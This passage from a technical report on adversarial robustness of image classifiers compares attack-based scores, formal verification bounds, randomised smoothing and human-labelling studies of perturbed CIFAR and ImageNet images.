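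The effect appears in Croce and Hein's comparison of untargeted and targeted APGD with the DLR loss. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network and a CIFAR-100 network trained with the same method, which starts from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower under the targeted attack than under the untargeted one, falling from 56.96% to 54.94% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.66% to 28.48% on CIFAR-100. These are relative drops of about 4% and 10%.

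Leaving out most of the wrong classes seems to matter less than not using targeted attacks at all. The MALT attack chooses its target classes by their estimated distance instead of their logits. According to RobustBench, it lowered the score of the leading CIFAR-100 network from 42.67% to 42.66%, and that of a smaller network from 38.83% to 38.77%. AutoAttack therefore missed very little on these two networks by targeting only nine classes. These results are weaker evidence for ImageNet, where nine classes are a much smaller share of the total.

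### Drops on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Croce and Hein tested three training methods on both CIFAR-10 and a dataset with more classes, and tested one of the methods under two norms. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The third column shows the accuracy reported in the original paper, and the fourth shows the accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, which helps separate the effect of a weak original attack from the effect of targeting.

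| Method and dataset | Budget | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.4 | 57.23 | 54.92 | 2.5 |
| Pre-training, CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 33.5 | 33.02 | 28.42 | 5.1 |
| Early stopping, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 58 | 57.00 | 53.42 | 4.6 |
| Early stopping, CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 20.57 | 18.95 | 9.2 |
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.29 | 51.72 | 49.25 | 4.0 |
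| PGD-AT, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 33.38 | 31.0 | 27.6 | 5.8 |
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 70.11 | 69.62 | 69.24 | 0.9 |
| PGD-AT, ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 35.09 | 31.5 | 28.3 | 6.8 |

The drop is larger on the dataset with more classes in all four pairs, but most of the pairs differ in other ways too. For early stopping, the CIFAR-10 network is a WideResNet-34-20 and the CIFAR-100 network a much smaller ResNet-18. Most of the 9.2-point drop on CIFAR-100 also appears when APGD runs with plain cross-entropy, before the loss or the target changes. The original attack was probably weak, or the authors released a different checkpoint from the one they reported. AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy by a further 1.6 points for the CIFAR-100 network and 3.6 for the CIFAR-10 network. The ImageNet pairs differ in perturbation budget and image size, and Croce and Hein attacked only 1,000 ImageNet images.

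The pre-training pair gives the cleanest comparison, because both networks are WideResNet-28-10s tested with the same perturbation budget. APGD with cross-entropy loss barely changes either reported score. Targeted and other attacks then lower the scores by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100.

Pan and Yao's benchmark of fast training methods is a better-controlled comparison because it used the same protocol on every dataset. For PGD-AT with averaged weights, accuracy was higher under PGD-50 than under AutoAttack by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 5.0 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 6.4 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). AutoAttack broke 7%, 16% and 24%, respectively, of the images that survived PGD-50. For the best single-step methods, the gap in points barely grew from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, but the share of surviving images that AutoAttack broke still rose.

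There is good evidence that PGD misses a larger share of adversarial examples on the datasets with more classes, but weaker evidence that the number of classes causes this. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and number of training images as CIFAR-10, but it has a tenth as many images per class, and its classes are harder to tell apart. Either difference could leave more images close to several decision boundaries. CIFAR-100 also has 20 broader labels, so researchers could test the effect of the number of classes by training on the same images with 20 classes and with 100.

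Other dataset effects have different causes. The instability of TRADES runs on CIFAR-100 comes from training, and the gap on two-faced images mostly follows the difference between clean and robust accuracy.

### Budgets and the size of the gap

ImageNet evaluations usually use a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR budget, so their scores are not comparable with CIFAR scores. *VanillaBench* reports a mean robust accuracy of 46.69% on ImageNet and 32.12% on CIFAR-100 for the networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, but this does not show that ImageNet is easier to defend.

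Doubling the budget does not convert an ImageNet score at 4/255 into a CIFAR score at 8/255. An ImageNet picture cropped to 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR image, so the ImageNet attacker can change far more values, though each by only half as much. Changing every value by the full budget gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 6.1 on ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR.

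Croce and Hein's tests of JEM, a classifier that also learns which images are likely, show how strongly a single network's score depends on ε. One version kept 47.97% accuracy at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. The original paper had reported 72.6% and 47.6%, so the overestimate grew from 24.6 points at the smaller budget to 37.7 at the larger one. Two other versions of JEM followed the same pattern. These networks used no adversarial training, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to PGD-AT.

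Apparent and true robust accuracy are equal at ε = 0 and, if the attack is sound, both reach zero at a very large ε. The gap between them is therefore largest at some intermediate ε, which depends on the network. So a gap of 4 points at both ε = 4/255 and ε = 8/255 is weak evidence of which evaluation was better.

A small change in the perturbation budget can also change which network scores best. Schott and colleagues compared the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with their own classifier, which rounds the pixels and then picks the digit that could most plausibly have produced the image. Mądry's network was more accurate at 0.3, the budget it was trained for, but Schott's was more accurate at 0.35.

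### The highest scores in 2026

The table gives the leading AutoAttack scores under the ℓ∞ norm. The CIFAR figures come from the April 2026 RobustBench leaderboard, and the first ImageNet figure comes from *VanillaBench*, which used the leaderboard in July 2026. The last column also takes account of attacks other than AutoAttack.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Extra training images | AutoAttack | Best known |
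|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same with MeanSparse | 300 million synthetic | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | The same with MeanSparse | 50 million synthetic | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | Probably none | 62.12 | Unclear |
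| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g (AdvXL) | About 1.3 billion from the web | 71.0 | Not listed |

MeanSparse is an operator added to a network after adversarial training. It removes small variations in the network's internal features by replacing values near the average with the average, which flattens part of the function and weakens the gradient. MeanSparse raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, but when the attacker uses BPDA to compute gradients past the operator, both networks score slightly lower than they do without it. The reversal is larger for a third pair on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where the plain network scores 71.07% and the MeanSparse version scores 72.08% under AutoAttack but 68.94% with BPDA.

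The 62.12% for ImageNet is a MeanSparse score under AutoAttack alone, so it is probably too high as well. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) treats a different Swin-L, by Xu and colleagues, as the leading ImageNet entry, possibly because a stronger attack had lowered the MeanSparse score.

The highest ImageNet figure, 71.0% under AutoAttack, is not on the leaderboard. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* for a network with about a billion parameters that they trained on more than a billion web images. The leaderboard may be missing other strong networks too, since its newest entry dates from 2024.

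Differences in training data make it hard to use these scores to compare methods or datasets. Most of the leading CIFAR-10 entries use tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images, which the leaderboard does not count as extra data, presumably because the image generator learned only from the original training set. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 listed networks use no extra data. The 71.0% score therefore reflects a larger network and about a thousand times as many images, and it does not show how much more robust ImageNet classifiers are than CIFAR-10 ones.

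### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different sample of the same kind of images would give a slightly different score. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% accuracy the interval is as follows.

| Test images | Typical use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Costly attacks, many ImageNet tests | ±3.1 points |
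| 5,000 | RobustBench's ImageNet subset | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | Full CIFAR test set | ±1.0 point |

Tests on 1,000 images remain common. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives PGD-100 and AutoAttack scores for four ImageNet networks on 1,000 random images. It checks published scores by rerunning the attacks on the same 1,000 images, which can reveal a coding mistake but does not reduce the sampling error. Wang tested on a quarter of the CIFAR test images and found that scores moved by about half a point, well within the variation expected by chance.

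Among the ten CIFAR-10 networks with the highest best-known scores on the leaderboard, seven of the nine gaps between neighbouring scores are smaller than the interval of about ±0.9 points around each score. For example, the networks in third and fourth place score 71.59% and 71.07%.

Comparing such intervals is too strict a test, however, because every network is tested on the same images. If two networks' results differ on a share d of the images, the interval for the difference between their scores is about ±1.96 · √(d/n). If 10% of the results differ on 10,000 images, the interval is ±0.6 points, so the half-point difference between third and fourth place could still be due to chance.

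The same calculation applies to *EasyRobust* (2025), a training toolkit whose Swin-S network scored 1.52 points higher than another group's XCiT-M12 on 5,000 ImageNet images. The difference is larger than chance would explain if the networks disagree on fewer than about 30% of the images. Even then, the result is weak evidence about the training methods because the networks have different architectures.

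Sampling error matters much less for the drop under a stronger attack, provided that both attacks use the same images. If AutoAttack breaks 30 more images out of 1,000 than PGD did, the PGD score for those images was at least 3 points too high. Only the estimate for new images is uncertain, and its interval is about ±1.1 points rather than ±3.1. MALT's reduction of 0.01 points on CIFAR-100 is therefore real but tiny, since it means that the attack broke one more image.

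If the reported ImageNet score of 33.38% came from the full validation set, the drop to 27.6% is less certain, because Croce and Hein measured the lower score on 1,000 images. The interval around 27.6% is ±2.8 points, so the drop on the full set could be from about 3 to 9 points. The part of the drop from 31.0% to 27.6% does not have this problem, since both scores come from the same 1,000 images.

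## Lower bounds from verification and images whose true label has changed

However many images a test uses, an attack gives only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Formal verification gives a lower one. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify an image, and certified accuracy is the share of test images for which it succeeds. Hence

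certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ apparent robust accuracy.

Suppose an attack breaks 50 of 100 test images and a verifier proves that 42 are safe. True robust accuracy is then between 42% and 50%, because the other 8 images have been neither broken nor proven safe.

### Interval bounds on two neurons

The simplest method of proof, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each neuron can take, layer by layer. Take a tiny network that receives two colour values. Let s and t be the attacker's changes to them as fractions of ε, so that each lies between −1 and 1. The network has two hidden neurons,

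h₁ = max(0, s + t),  h₂ = max(0, s − t),

and the margin of the correct class is

m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The image is safe if m stays positive for every allowed s and t.

Both s + t and s − t range from −2 to 2, so each neuron's output ranges from 0 to 2. The interval bound on the margin is therefore 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, and the proof fails. But no perturbation produces this margin, because h₁ reaches 2 only when t is 1, and h₂ only when t is −1. The lowest margin an attacker can achieve is 0.5. The problem gets worse in a deep network because each layer starts from the previous layer's exaggerated ranges.

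Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between −2 and 2, the line v/2 + 1 is never below max(0, v). Applying it to both neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (s + t)/2 + 1 + (s − t)/2 + 1 = s + 2 ≤ 3.

The terms in t cancel, and the bound on the margin improves to −0.5. That is still negative, so the verifier divides the problem into cases:

- If s + t ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5.
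- If s + t ≥ 0 and s − t ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5.
- If s + t and s − t are both at least 0, then h₁ + h₂ = 2s, which is at most 2, so the margin is again at least 0.5.

These cases cover every allowed perturbation, which completes the proof.

### Exact solvers and branch and bound

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, hand the case analysis to a general-purpose solver. For a neuron y = max(0, v), where v lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, they add a switch a that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

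y ≥ 0,  y ≥ v,  y ≤ u · a,  y ≤ v − l · (1 − a).

The constraints force y = v when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The solver searches for an allowed perturbation that makes the margin negative. It either finds one, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists. Such verifiers are complete, meaning that they can decide every image given enough time. Interval and linear bounds without case-splitting are incomplete, because a failed proof leaves the image undecided.

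Verification can take too long because each switch can double the number of cases, so 30 switches can produce more than a billion. A neuron needs no switch if its input can't change sign, so Tjeng and colleagues first bound every neuron with interval arithmetic and use a slower, tighter method only when the sign is still uncertain. On one MNIST network, trained with an upper bound on the worst-case loss, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image at ε = 0.1. It didn't have to split any cases for at least half of the images.

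They were also the first to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at a budget of 0.1, a third of the usual 0.3. The verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest, so true robust accuracy was 95.62%.

The leading verifier today is α,β-CROWN, which won the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It combines linear bounds with case-splitting, as in the example above, and runs on graphics processors. A line that bounds a neuron from below can have any slope from 0 to 1, and α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes that give the tightest result. β-CROWN then includes the condition that defines each case, such as s + t ≥ 0, in the bound calculation. The program also adds cutting planes, which are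 extra constraints that tighten the bounds further.

A complete verifier can also be used as an attack. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack on every network they compared. The 2026 competition included 60 artificial problems, some with counterexamples deliberately hidden from PGD. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, while a simple PGD baseline found none. However, the α,β-CROWN team had proposed these problems, and ordinary networks may have far fewer adversarial examples that PGD misses.

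### Networks with a narrow bracket

The gap between the two limits is small mainly for networks trained to be verifiable. Because its attack is imperfect, adversarial training minimises only a lower limit on the worst-case loss. Interval bounds give an upper limit, and certified training minimises that instead, or a mixture of both. A method called MTL-IBP uses

(1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_interval,

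where α sets the weight of the interval loss. AD-CERT, introduced by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the PGD part. It trains the network to give an attacked image the same probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the clean one.

The table shows the limits for small seven-layer convolutional networks. For AD-CERT, the upper limit is accuracy under AutoAttack. For the MTL-IBP networks in the competition report, it is certified accuracy plus the share of images on which α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds.

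| Training | Dataset and ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25 | 98.53 | 98.55 | 0.02 |
| AD-CERT | MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85 | 93.98 | 94.64 | 0.66 |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 | 65.08 | 68.39 | 3.31 |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 36.69 | 0.85 |
| AD-CERT | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 | 28.19 | 31.14 | 2.95 |
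| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 72.62 | 6.58 |
| MTL-IBP, wider network | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 74.61 | 14.33 |
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 36.83 | 1.34 |
| MTL-IBP, wider network | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 32.36 | 4.01 |

At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, AutoAttack overstates the AD-CERT network's robustness by at most 0.85 points. This limit is proved, and no attack alone could have established it. It is weak evidence about other networks, though, because certified training favours simple networks on which attacks probably also work well.

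Certified accuracy depends on both how robust a network is and how easy it is to verify. At 2/255, the wider MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrower one's, but the ranges of possible robust accuracy for the two networks overlap, so either could be more robust.

Guarantees also come with lower accuracy. At 8/255 the AD-CERT network classifies only 53.69% of clean images correctly, compared with 73.55% for its teacher, which has the same architecture. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for this budget is 40.39%, from SortNet, a specialised design. The leading AutoAttack scores are much higher, but they come from far larger networks.

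### Where the bracket is too wide

For the adversarially trained teachers, the lower bound is almost useless. AutoAttack left the CIFAR-10 teacher with 41.99% accuracy at 8/255, and Melis and colleagues give its certified accuracy as roughly zero. They tried to verify only the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, and verified none. If those ten are typical, the share the verifier could prove might still be as high as 26%. Given the AutoAttack result, probably only about four of the ten could have been verified at all. The test shows that verification is slow for this network, but it doesn't establish that certified accuracy is near zero.

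Two networks can still be ranked if one's lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit. On MNIST at 0.3, the AD-CERT network has a certified accuracy of 93.98%, while its teacher scores 93.83% under AutoAttack. The AD-CERT network is therefore more robust on the 10,000 test images, by at least 15 images, and no future attack can change that.

The competition's other results show how large a network verifiers can handle, but they aren't certified accuracies, because the organisers left many easy images out of the problem sets. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the problems on two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and 88.5% on a Tiny-ImageNet network of similar size. It also settled all 18 problems on an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, though some of these allow changes to only one pixel.

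Two small vision transformers, trained mainly with PGD, are closer to the adversarially trained classifiers this report covers. The competition tested them on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, and α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the selected images safe. Their clean accuracies are only about 60%, and they have fewer than 80,000 parameters, compared with more than 300 million for the network with the 73.71% leaderboard score.

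Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, although it settled only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems. ACT may be right about the transformer problems, but the test can't confirm it, because a program that always answered "safe" would also have scored 100%. The problem set excludes images that a strong PGD attack could break, and no competitor found a counterexample. Across the main competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 10 for ACT and 94 for a verifier called NeuralSAT. Rounding also casts doubt on many proofs, because they assume exact arithmetic and real networks don't use it. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

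### Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for large networks without examining their neurons. It builds a new classifier g from the original network f. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise to many copies, runs f on each and returns the most common answer. If f gives that answer with probability at least p, then g keeps it for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

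R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula holds because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies. After a move of length r, the probability of the original answer is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

Jung and Szyller used σ = 0.25 in their audit. They used 100 noisy copies to choose the candidate class and 10,000 more to estimate p, allowing a 0.1% chance of overestimating it. If the estimate is 0.90, R is 0.32. If the estimate is below 0.5, the classifier abstains.

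The guarantee covers g, not f. Suppose f classifies 95% of the noisy copies of an image correctly, but an attacker finds a perturbation that fools it. Even then, g can be certified on that image, because f still classifies most noisy copies of the attacked image correctly. Certified accuracy for g is therefore not a lower bound on the true robust accuracy of f. Deploying g provides the guarantee, but requires thousands of runs of f for every prediction.

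The certificates also use a different norm, ℓ2. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, this set-up can't certify an ℓ2 radius above about 0.80. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations with ℓ2 lengths of up to 1.74, so these certificates can't cover it.

### Perturbations that change what people see

The definition of true robust accuracy assumes that the original label stays correct for every perturbation within the budget. If a perturbation of 8/255 makes a picture of a horse look like a dog, a network that answers "dog" is still counted as wrong, even though most people would give the same answer.

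The main study of this problem is by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They first asked how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with formulas of the form

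L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The constants A, B, a, b and E come from the fit, with adjustments for image quality. As N and D grow, the loss approaches E. Even with perfect synthetic images, E corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the paper's best network needed.

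The formulas also indicated that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their training data. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, by about a point with the same training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used more compute to train the network that scored 73.71% on the leaderboard.

AutoAttack fooled this network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled the attacked versions of these images and stated whether their confidence was high or low. The three people then labelled the originals. On average, they got about 64% of the attacked images right. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images perfectly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit that the formulas predict.

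The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Under this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, and the rest showed no clear object. Removing the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

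### How firm the human ceiling is

The study gives good reason to think that some attacked images no longer show their label, but the 90% ceiling is much less certain. The human score is also an apparent robust accuracy, because AutoAttack generated the perturbations to fool the network, not people. An attack aimed at people might lower their score further.

Some of the human errors are also unrelated to the attack. The three people did 25% worse on attacked images than on the originals. If that figure is in percentage points, they mislabelled about 11% of the originals, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points they lost. They labelled the originals after seeing the attacked versions, which may have helped them, and as team members they probably knew what the study was testing.

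Removing invalid images only from the network's failures biases its accuracy upward. Some of the 7,371 images that it classified "correctly" under attack may also have stopped looking like their labels, in which case answers that people would call wrong are counted as correct. The same problem affects certificates. If the budget around a picture of a horse contains a convincing dog, a proof that the network answers "horse" throughout the budget also proves that it misclassifies the dog.

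The limit predicted by the scaling formulas is extrapolated a long way, from networks that score below 75% to one too expensive for anyone to train. It may match the human score only by coincidence, since the human score depends on which network the attack targeted.

The correction is also specific to this network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Subtracting the same 727 images from a weaker network's test would therefore probably overcorrect its score. Invalid images make a network look less robust than it is and weak attacks make it look more robust, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

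Later work supports the concern but does not measure it precisely. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that perturbations of 8/255 that fooled one defence "not infrequently" changed human perception in similar ways. It gives no count, and it is part of a dispute about whether that defence had been broken. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people rarely noticed small perturbations but usually noticed those of 8/255. This result casts doubt on the idea that perturbations of that size are imperceptible, but not on the labels, because a person can notice that a picture of a horse has been altered and still see a horse.

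*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* fits another scaling law, in which ten times as much data lowers attack success by about 3.2% and a model ten times as large lowers it by about 13.4%. This law is not evidence for or against the 90% limit, because it is logarithmic, and so has no plateau, and because the tests used other kinds of image change. No later study seems to have repeated the CIFAR-10 labelling with outside participants, and the estimate of 727 invalid images still rests on three researchers and GPT-4.
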